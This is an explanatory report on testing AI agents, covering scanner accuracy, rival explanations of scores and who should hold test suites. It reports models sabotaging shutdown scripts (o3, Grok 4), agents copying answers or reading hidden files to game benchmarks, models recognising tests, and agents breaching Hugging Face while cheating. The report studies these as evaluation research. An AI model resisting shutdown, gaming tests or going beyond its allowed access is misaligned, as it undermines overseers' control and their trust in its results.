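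| Flaw | Scanned | Checked by people | Flaws confirmed | GPT-5.4: sensitivity / specificity | Claude Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 1,081 | 333 | 62 | 70% / 84% | 42% / 95% |
| Answer format ambiguity | 895 | 163 | 20 | 25% / 97% | 45% / 89% |
| Guessing | 256 | 79 | 19 | 93% / 86% | 44% / 94% |
| Tool failure | 895 | 167 | 10 | 74% / 89% | 17% / 92% |

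The researchers checked a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, then weighted the results to represent the whole set. The estimates are still rough because they found few flaws. For tool failures, the GPT-5.4 scanner's sensitivity could be anywhere from 42% to 100%.

When flaws are rare, most of a scanner's flags can be false alarms even if its specificity is high. When GPT-5.4 scanned transcripts for tool failures, it correctly passed 89% of those without any, but there were so many of these that about five in six of its flags were false alarms. Some false alarms were triggered by normal features of a benchmark. On CORE-Bench, agents are supposed to install missing software themselves, but the scanner reported the missing software as a fault. On τ²-bench, it flagged the simulated customer's messages as leaked information.

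The measured accuracy may be too high because the people who labelled the test transcripts could see the scanners' results. They may have accepted some flags that they would not have raised themselves, and overlooked flaws that the scanners missed. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that long transcripts are hard to grade and that their reviewers may have missed some violations.

The scanners did find real problems. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, one task required running three programs and reading two labels from the resulting graph. The agent read the labels from the plotting code without running the programs. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent found the developers' later fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments. Both runs would look like ordinary passes in a table of scores.

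Mohl and colleagues also worked out how many transcripts someone should read before concluding that a flaw is rare. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain the flaw and a reader notices it 80% of the time. The reader then has a 4% chance of finding it in any one transcript, and about a 5% chance (0.96⁷⁵) of finding nothing in 75. Finding nothing in 75 transcripts is therefore fairly good evidence that fewer than 5% contain the flaw. A scanner that detects the flaw only 50% of the time would need to check about 120 transcripts for equally strong evidence.

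A scanner will rarely return 120 clean results, because with a specificity of 84% it would flag about 19 of 120 sound transcripts by mistake. A person would have to read those 19, which is still less work than reading 75 in full, and could start with the passages the scanner quotes. But a scanner cannot find a fault that leaves no trace in the transcript, such as an error in the scoring code.

Some transcripts are now too long for one person to read. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe an AI research task in which one agent started 79 sub-agents and the run produced almost 13 million tokens (word fragments). Their software divides a run into phases, uses a language model to label each one, and links every label to the original messages so a reviewer can check it. It can also ask several models for the same label and report how often they agree. The researchers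 caution that agreement doesn't show that a label is correct. Establishing that would normally require comparing the label with an expert's judgement.

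## How are rival explanations of a result tested?

A correct score can still support a wrong conclusion. Suppose the refund agent passes 90% of its fixtures, every planned run reached the grader, and the expected outcomes are right. The builder concludes that her agent will follow whatever refund policy a shop gives it. But 30 days is a common refund period, so the agent may have learned that number in training and be ignoring the shop's policy. Assuming 30 days is a *rival explanation*, a cause other than the claimed ability or tendency that would give the same score.

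Repeating the same fixtures can't settle the matter. The tester needs a situation in which the two explanations predict different results.

1. State the claim so that a result could contradict it. Here the claim is that the agent applies the refund period written in its policy.
2. List the other causes that would give the same score, including dull ones.
3. For each rival, find a case where it and the claim predict different results. If the policy allows 17 days and a customer asks between day 18 and day 30, an agent that reads the policy refuses, and an agent that assumes 30 days pays.
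4. Change one factor and hold the rest fixed. The tester edits the number in the policy but keeps the same orders, customers, tools and model.
5. Write down beforehand what would count against the claim. With 40 such requests, that could be fewer than 32 correct refusals. An agent that is right 90% of the time would fall below 32 only about 1.5% of the time, while an agent that assumes 30 days would refuse almost nobody.

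Requests on day 5 or day 45 would not help the tester choose between the two explanations, because both predict that the agent will answer correctly. If the agent refuses 20 of the 40 requests, neither explanation fits, and the tester should look for a third. Perhaps the agent opens the policy only when a customer mentions it.

Even this small edit may change more than the tester intended, because an unusually short period could make the agent stricter with everyone. A second version with a 45-day policy would reveal this, since an agent that had merely become stricter would wrongly refuse requests between day 31 and day 45.

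### Controls for common rivals

The same few rivals come up in many evaluations, and each has a usual control.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that points to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | New or altered items of matched difficulty | The score drops on the new items |
| Guessing | Agents that do nothing or answer at random | They score nearly as well |
| Answer format | The same questions in a second format | The score changes with the format |
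| Output limits | A higher limit, with a log of why each answer ended | Cut-off answers become complete and correct |
| Scaffold | Every model in every scaffold | The gap between models changes with the scaffold |
| Ambiguous instructions | A sentence that says which instruction takes priority | The behaviour stops |
| Awareness of being tested | Matched fixtures with and without signs of a test | The behaviour changes when the signs disappear |
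| Chance | More items, compared one by one | The difference shrinks towards zero |

Chance is often the easiest rival explanation to check. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compares GPT-5's performance on the US law-school admission test with its thinking mode on and off. On an official test of 77 questions, the model scored 98.7% with thinking and 93.5% without. That gap of 5.2 points comes from only four questions, all of which it got right with thinking and wrong without. If thinking made no difference, each of the four would be equally likely to favor either mode, and all four would favor the same mode with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%.

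On a larger set of 1,037 questions, the gap was smaller (3.4 points), but the evidence was much stronger. With thinking, 38 answers changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

Rival explanations can also be tested by checking where an effect appears. In the larger set, thinking added 3.9 points to Claude Opus 4's score in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension. That pattern fits the idea that thinking helps with inference. If thinking only reduced careless mistakes in giving the answer, the gains would probably be similar in both parts.

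A control can also show that the same wording shifts two models' answers in opposite directions. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tests whether models are fooled by pictures in which two equal shapes look different in size. In one condition, researchers told the models that the shape that usually looks smaller was slightly larger, then asked which looked larger. The models still mostly chose the shape that usually looks larger. Taken alone, this result suggests that the illusion overrode the false statement.

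But the researchers also used the sentence on control images, where they chose the false side at random. Claude Sonnet mostly named the side given in the sentence, so on the illusion images it went against a sentence it otherwise tended to follow. Claude Haiku, run without thinking, named the opposite side 69% of the time, apparently because it read the wording as a contrast. For Haiku, the sentence could have produced much of what looked like an illusion.

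### Failing models or impossible puzzles

One widely publicised dispute about rival explanations concerned puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. They chose puzzles because they could make them larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

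Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger puzzles. They also wrote less near that point, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning.

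One objection was that the models failed because they reached their token limit. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a full list of moves for n disks takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1). Twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, and 13 need about 82,000, which doesn't. The limit could therefore explain failures only from 13 disks upwards, but the models were already failing at eight, where the list takes about 2,550 tokens.

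An earlier draft of Lawsen's comment put the largest solvable size at six or seven disks, much closer to the observed collapse. It assumed that models rewrite the whole list at every step of their reasoning. Readers pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. According to The Decoder, he later said that the comment, most of which Claude Opus wrote, was a joke filled with errors. The objection still deserves consideration, and other critics raised it too.

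Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, tested directly whether truncation explained the failures. They repeated the puzzle with up to eight disks, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models, with and without reasoning. Accuracy collapsed even though no answer reached their limit of 30,000 tokens, so truncation can't explain these failures. They made only one attempt per condition.

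A model might also stop because it predicts that the list will be too long. Lawrence Chan reproduced the Hanoi experiment in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) and read the model's output. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to complete by hand. It gave the correct algorithm, then wrote a wrong list of moves without working it out. This is a simple explanation for the shorter answers that Shojaee and colleagues found counterintuitive.

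Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the first wrong move comes early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 for ten. This is good evidence against truncation but weaker evidence against Chan's explanation, because a model that writes a list without working it out would also go wrong early. But Chan's observation starts at nine disks, so it doesn't explain the first failures at seven and eight.

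Small random errors may also add up over a long list. To test this, the Apple team ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness in its choice of words. With the usual randomness, the model had solved 18.2% at eight disks and collapsed at nine. At temperature zero, it failed completely at eight. Randomness was evidently not the cause, but a model can still make mistakes without it.

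A rough calculation tests the broader idea that Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes errors at a constant rate. If half of its attempts at eight disks go wrong by move 40, the error rate is about 1.7% per move. At that rate, the model would complete all 255 moves about 1% of the time, which fits the collapse. But it would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 58% of the time, and it was almost perfect there, so its error rate per move must rise with the size of the puzzle.

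The objection to another of the four puzzles, River Crossing, was decisive. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people and increased the number of pairs beyond five, but with that boat the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The grader had therefore recorded failures on tasks that nobody could have completed. Requiring a reference solution for each size would have exposed this fault.

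The revised paper drops those sizes and notes that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. The evidence for a collapse in River Crossing therefore comes from a few small puzzles.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, ten times each. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had great difficulty with five pairs and a boat for three. Size alone is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is, and the large version is easier than it sounds because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. Still, Gemini could write a long solution correctly when the moves followed a simple pattern.

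### Controls that changed the task

For the Tower of Hanoi, researchers tried three ways to remove the burden of writing a long list. Each one also changed something else.

Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models did this very accurately in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Writing a program spares the model from listing every move, but also from carrying out the steps. The algorithm is in many textbooks, so a model can write the program from memory and still be unable to follow it for 255 moves.

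Dellibarda Varela and colleagues divided the solution into short stages, giving Gemini the current position at each stage and asking for the next few moves. It still failed consistently with about eight disks or more. Output length was no longer a problem, but the model now had to use an unfamiliar position to work out where it was in the solution. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, struggling with as few as four disks and often moving the same disks back and forth.

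Su and colleagues let models make one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, yet they failed on smaller puzzles than before. At eight disks, they often repeated earlier sequences of moves. The experiment used the versions without extended reasoning, so applying its results to reasoning models is a guess, as the researchers acknowledge.

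A more selective design keeps the task the same and identifies the kind of mistake. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy in the prompt and requires it to write every move together with the resulting position. This separates mistakes in choosing, where the move is wrong but the position correctly follows from it, from mistakes in keeping track, where the move is correct but the position is wrong. The researchers can also give the model one position at a time, with no history, to see whether a long record of earlier steps causes the errors.

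The reruns support the conclusion that these 2025 models could not reliably carry out the Hanoi procedure beyond about eight disks, even with room to write out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues found the same when the prompt contained the algorithm. This is far from showing that the models can't reason in general. Chan argues that people would also write a program instead of listing 1,023 moves by hand, and nobody takes that as proof that people can't reason.

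### A new scaffold and a corrected grader

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for reproducing scientific papers, rose from 42% to 95% within days in late 2025, although the model had not changed. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, describes two things that had.

The team had used its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it scored 78%. He also found grading mistakes in nine tasks. The team regraded eight of them as correct and removed the ninth, which depended on data that was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%. The scaffold accounts for 36 points of the 53-point rise and the grading for 18, which don't add up exactly because of rounding.

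That division depends on the order of the changes, because one of the four combinations is missing.

| | Original grading | Corrected grading |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 42% | Not reported |
| Claude Code | 78% | 95% |

The percentages correspond to 19 of 45 tasks for CORE-Agent and 35 of 45 for Claude Code under the original grading, and to 42 of 44 for Claude Code after the correction. The corrections would leave CORE-Agent with 19 passes if they helped on none of the eight regraded tasks, and with 27 if they helped on all eight. Claude Code's advantage under the corrected grading could therefore be anywhere from 15 to 23 tasks, or about 34 to 52 percentage points. The team could narrow this range by regrading the stored CORE-Agent runs.

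The grading errors had gone unnoticed partly because early agents rarely got far enough to encounter them. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few of their failures came from such errors. To allow for small variations, the team had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a statistical range. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other tasks could be read in more than one way.

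The scaffold's effect also varied by model. The leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard* gives results for three other Claude models, all under the original grading.

| Model | Tasks passed with CORE-Agent, of 45 | Tasks passed with Claude Code, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 19 | 35 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 28 |
| Sonnet 4 | 15 | 21 |
| Opus 4.1 | 23 | 19 |

Opus 4.1 looks better than Opus 4.5 when both use CORE-Agent, but far worse when both use Claude Code. Each score comes from a single run of the suite, so chance could explain why Opus 4.1 solved four fewer tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but it is unlikely to explain why Opus 4.5 solved 16 more.

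The team offers two possible explanations for the jump and doesn't claim to know which is right. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by removing the instructions from CORE-Agent and by running strong models from other companies in Claude Code. If the instructions are the problem, Opus 4.5 should improve without them. If the tuning matters most, other companies' models should gain little from the switch.

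Memorisation is another rival explanation, since the papers and their code are public. The team had prepared a second test set from different papers, to open once an agent passed 80%. Those papers are also public, so the second set doesn't rule out memorisation, but no builder could have tuned an agent to its tasks.

### One model with scores of 62.7% and 99.9%

A similar question arose in September 2026 over GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must figure out how unfamiliar interactive environments work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the same day, each with a different scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

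The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, so 62.7% is the figure to use when comparing Astra with its competitors, as the foundation does. The Provider Adapter harness includes features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the material available to it during a long run. The 99.9% therefore measures the model together with OpenAI's software, and is more relevant to someone who will use both.

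Both scores belong to one model on one date, so the 37-point difference is not progress. The 99.9% is real, but the model does not account for all of it. The comparison does not show whether OpenAI's features would help any strong model or suit only Astra. Running a competitor's model with the same features would help answer that, as would comparing competitors' models when each runs with the best software its maker can supply.

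OpenAI describes the benchmark as saturated. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence. Neither score could establish whether it is, because changing the harness tests only one rival explanation.

### Self-preservation or conflicting instructions

Rival explanations are harder to separate when the claim concerns a model's motives. In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. It could run commands on that computer, including ones that would disable the shutdown script. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt included an instruction to allow itself to be shut down, o3 still sabotaged the shutdown in seven of 100 runs.

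The model had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. It couldn't follow both, and the prompt didn't say which mattered more. Many readers took the disabled script as a sign of self-preservation, but a model with no interest in its own survival might disable it just to complete its work.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether models sabotaged a shutdown to preserve themselves or because their instructions were ambiguous. When they added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems the models had been given, the sabotage disappeared in all three models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. They also read Gemini's reasoning, which was about completing the task. When they removed the conflicting task and only asked the models to shut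 down, the models always complied.

This is strong evidence that the conflict mattered in those models. It is weaker evidence against self-preservation, because the new wording was more forceful as well as clearer, and a model with a weak tendency to protect itself might also obey a firmer order. A control that better separates the two explanations would keep the original wording but replace the shutdown with something that ends the task and leaves the model running, such as a script that deletes the remaining problems. If models sabotage that script just as often, a tendency to finish the task is enough to explain the behaviour.

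Palisade responded by testing more models and many more versions of the prompt in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). Clearer and stronger instructions changed how often models resisted. But some models, including Grok 4, still interfered with shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to, in as many as 97% of runs in one condition. Palisade thought ambiguous instructions couldn't be the whole explanation.

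The two sets of results are compatible because they cover different models and prompts. Conflicting instructions seem to explain the behaviour in some models but not all. Showing that ambiguity is not a sufficient explanation doesn't establish that self-preservation is the cause, though. A strong habit of finishing tasks, or a habit of giving some parts of the prompt too little weight, could also produce the behaviour under a clearer prompt.

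### Awareness of being tested

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. An exercise that combines trivial maths problems with an easily edited shutdown script looks like a test. The model might treat the script as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve, and the result would then overstate its tendency to resist shutdown. In other cases, a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use.

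Language models from 2025 could often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of transcripts from both. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

A model can recognise a test without acting on that recognition. To check whether recognition affects behaviour, a tester can prepare pairs of fixtures that require the same decision and differ only in signs of a test, such as round numbers, placeholder names or an empty mailbox. The tester then measures how often the model recognises the test and what it does in each version. If removing the signs lowers recognition but doesn't change the behaviour, recognition is a poor explanation of that behaviour.

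The control also changes the difficulty of the task, because a realistic mailbox contains more distractions than an empty one, and the model may do worse for that reason. Evaluators can check this by adding the same amount of material to both versions and making it realistic in only one. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a transcript with no comment about testing is weak evidence that it didn't notice.

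### Did the exposed answer earn the score?

Agents can sometimes get the answers to a test, for example when a benchmark's solutions are online or a hidden file is readable. Such access is a rival explanation for a score, but finding it doesn't show that it produced the score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (July 2026) proposed checking separately whether the answer or some other shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit.

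These three don't always occur together. An agent may open a hidden file and then submit work that doesn't depend on it, so the file didn't raise its score. It may copy leaked answers and receive no points for them. A broken grader may also give full marks to an empty submission, making the score misleading even though the agent exploited nothing.

The researchers built HackDetect, a tool in which a language model examines the task's rules, the transcript, the submitted work and the grader's record. The model must cite evidence for every link, and a program checks that the cited passages exist. HackDetect matched all 21 human labels on a set of transcripts, including some in which an agent read a hidden file but didn't use it.

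The team applied HackDetect to 2,385 transcripts from various agent benchmarks. The most striking result came from Frontier Science, where agents answer research questions and can search for information. Two models passed 494 of 960 runs. HackDetect found that 331 of those passes (67%) came from shortcuts, mostly finding the source paper and copying its solution.

The recorded pass rate is 51%. Without the 331 passes, it would be 17%. If HackDetect's verdicts are right, the agents' rate without shortcuts lies between those figures, because some agents that copied an answer might have worked it out themselves. In a sample of 53 transcripts, people agreed with 29 of HackDetect's 31 positive findings, but it missed nine of 38 cases of copying. Its judge, GPT-5.5, was also one of the two models whose runs were being judged.

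To measure how much a shortcut adds, Shao and colleagues define the *Mislead gap*:

G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it.

In one example, an agent had to infer from a dataset which variables cause which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. An agent that used this order scored 0.639, and 0.018 without it, so G, the difference, was 0.621. Shuffling the variables is an unusually good control because it removes the shortcut and leaves the intended problem unchanged.

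The gap for Frontier Science is harder to interpret. Transcripts that closely matched the source paper scored 0.850 on average and the others 0.403, a reported gap of 0.447. The researchers describe this as a comparison on the same tasks, but the runs in which agents found the source may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how long the agent persisted. Repeating every run with the source blocked would show more directly how much access to it affected scores.

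Without such a rerun, the records may not show which explanation is right. METR, which measures how well AI systems work on their own, reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring runs in which the model had cheated.

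How cheating is scored can change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50%. In an invented example, a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length, completes 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success and 50% if those runs are left out. The tasks would therefore lie beyond the horizon under the first method, within it under the second and exactly on it under the third.

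Counting cheating as failure gives the rate of honest success under the conditions of the test. The transcripts don't show what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat, so the other two rules fill in an unknown result, as the rules for missing runs do. METR didn't regard its June figures as robust. Until someone removes the shortcuts and repeats the runs, reporting a single number would hide the disagreement.

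### Explanations that nobody listed

Researchers can test only the rival explanations they have thought of. Nothing in the first version of Apple's paper indicated that some puzzles were impossible. The CORE-Bench team had checked every paper by hand but didn't anticipate how exact agreement among three runs would affect its grader.

A score can be misleading even when nothing in the agent's work looks suspicious. Shao and colleagues describe a test of running speed that used the same inputs for a warm-up and for the measurement. An agent stored its results during the warm-up, then looked them up in about 0.009 milliseconds during the timed run. Storing results is ordinary good programming, so only someone who knew how the test worked could see that the score no longer measured the speed of the algorithm. Once the problem is known, it is easy to control for by using new inputs for the measurement.

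Testers are less likely to miss a rival explanation if they read runs before choosing their controls. Chan read the models' answers and found that the models tended to avoid writing out long lists, which the table of scores did not show. It also helps to have someone who doubts the claim list the rival explanations, and to agree with that person beforehand on which result would change either side's mind. Critics raised the best objections to the puzzle and shutdown experiments only after the results had been published and made headlines.

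A narrower claim has fewer rival explanations. If the refund agent passes both the 17-day and the 45-day tests, its builder can say that the agent applies the number of days written in the policy. She can't yet say that it follows refund policies in general, because nobody has tested it with a different starting date, an exception for sale items or two conflicting clauses.

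## Who should write and hold the tests?

The builder of the refund agent will keep testing it herself whatever an outside tester does, because she may change its instructions several times a day and needs to know quickly after each change whether something broke. She can safely hold some of those tests herself, but someone else should hold the others.

### What builders do well

In its January 2026 engineering guide, Anthropic argues that builders should write their own tests and start early, because product requirements then translate naturally into test cases. A team that waits too long has to reverse-engineer its success criteria from a live system. Language models did much the same when they wrote tests from faulty code, so a builder's early tests are probably also the most independent.

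Anthropic distinguishes tests of new abilities from tests of old ones. A *capability suite* contains tasks that the agent still struggles with, so its pass rate starts low. Once the agent passes one of these tasks reliably, the task can move to a *regression suite*, which contains tasks that the agent already handles and should keep a pass rate close to 100%.

A regression suite with a pass rate "close to 100%" can still produce frequent false alarms. If an agent passes each of 50 fixtures 98% of the time, at least one will fail in 64% of complete runs (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The builder should therefore rerun a failed fixture several times before looking for a change that might have broken it.

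The builder can hold the regression suite with little risk because it is meant to reveal changes in behaviour. Even a test with a wrong expected outcome does that, although it will fail when somebody corrects the agent. Her capability score is less trustworthy, since she tunes the agent against it. The shop needs an *acceptance suite* to decide whether to buy or launch the agent, and the builder should neither write nor see it.

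Builders are also good at *elicitation*, or getting the best performance a system can give. An outsider who ran Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench with the benchmark team's scaffold instead of Anthropic's would have badly underestimated the model.

Developers have a strong incentive to use their skill at drawing out a model's abilities when they test a product. They have little incentive to do so when testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, because a low score makes release easier. One option is for the developer to supply its best scaffold and advice, while an outsider chooses the fixtures, runs them and keeps the transcripts.

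### What outsiders add, and what they lack

Developers accept the argument for outsiders, at least in principle. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes them as a protection against "self-confirmation". An outsider who has never worked on the refund agent has to ask when the 30 days begin, because she doesn't assume she already knows. She also has no launch that depends on the agent passing.

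An external evaluator can test only what the developer lets her reach. Until recently, external evaluators often received only the final model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. Apollo cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Even a perfect test of the final model would have come after the break-in. Apollo has an interest in more access for evaluators, but that doesn't affect its argument about timing.

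Outside evaluators can be as short of time and staff as they are of access. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that they first had two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which the researchers themselves said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Understaffed evaluators can therefore end up using one model to check another, and the two may share blind spots.

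Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Losing one contract would hardly threaten a firm as large as Accenture, but it still has an interest in protecting its partnership with Anthropic.

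Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on the developer. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepts no money from OpenAI for its current assessment at the company, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace, approves each team member, and decides on every request for more access. Under the IEEE's older definitions, Transluce has a good deal of financial independence but much less managerial independence.

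### Dividing the work

Since builders and outsiders fail in different ways, a company can divide the tests between them. The arrangements in the table can be combined.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Builders keep the regression suite, and another team in the company holds the acceptance suite | Tuning to the acceptance suite, and one builder's misreading | The company's interest in a launch, and any internal summary both teams rely on |
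| A third party writes and runs a sealed suite | Training on the items, and a grader with a stake in the result | Weak elicitation, and wrong expected outcomes that few people can inspect |
| Builders see only total scores | Fixes aimed at individual fixtures | Gradual leaks over many submissions |
| The tester publishes every score | Selective reporting | Any fault in the suite itself |

A builder can work out a suite's expected outcomes from total scores alone. Suppose she may submit a list of answers to 200 refund-or-refuse fixtures and learns only how many are right. She submits "refuse" for all of them, then changes one answer at a time to "refund". If the total rises, "refund" is correct for that fixture, and if it falls, "refuse" is. After about 200 submissions, she has every expected outcome. The holder of the suite can prevent this by running the agent instead of accepting lists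 of answers, and by limiting the number of attempts.

When the model runs on the developer's own servers, a third party can't fully seal the fixtures. It has to send every fixture to those servers, so the fixtures stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep or study them. The third party never has to send the expected outcomes, so they are much easier to protect.

The company and the outside testers have to agree, before the first run, on which results will be published. If five honest outsiders each test the refund agent on a different suite of 200 fixtures and the company releases only the highest score, that score will be inflated, and none of the outsiders could detect this from her own records. The inflation is the same as if the builder had tested five equally good versions and reported only the best score.

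A sealed test suite also gets less scrutiny than a public one. Anyone can examine the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but few people could have found the errors in FrontierMath's private answers. Someone other than the holder should therefore review a random sample of the suite under a confidentiality agreement.

### Who owned the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath shows that a test can have independent authors and still raise doubts about who holds it. Mathematicians outside the AI companies wrote its problems for Epoch AI, which announced the benchmark in November 2024. Many of them didn't know that OpenAI was paying for it. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on the benchmark. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI was the sponsor, but didn't say what OpenAI owned or could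 see.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the complaint public in January 2025. Epoch replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. One reader suggested that Epoch get the agreement in writing.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 250 of them and would get only the statements for the other 50, which were still in preparation. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share problems or answers with anyone else.

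None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or misreported its score, but no outsider could check. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying that he believed OpenAI's reporting was accurate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested the model itself on the held-out problems.

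Comparing scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 could expose a model that had memorised most of the solutions, but not one that had gained five points from them. If a model solves a quarter of the problems in both sets, the standard error is 6.1 points for its score on the 50 and 2.7 for its score on the 250. The difference between the scores has a standard error of 6.7 points, so a gap of up to about 13 points could easily be chance. OpenAI also has the statements of the 50 problems, so in principle it could have had its own experts solve them.

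The dispute affected disclosure more than ownership of the problems. Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It states beside its FrontierMath results that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset. Readers can now take that into account when comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's, but the competitor still can't study the same problems.

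### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. METR can now design its own tests, but the access doesn't require it to.

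OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Their tasks differ a lot, and only some involve independent fixtures.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Where the tests come from |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check four claims about whether models covertly subvert their developers | Apollo's own testing, together with OpenAI's data and results |
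| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR's own searches and experiments, within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Mostly OpenAI, with some of Transluce's own evaluations |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Goodfire's analysis software, mainly for the use of OpenAI's researchers |

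(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.)

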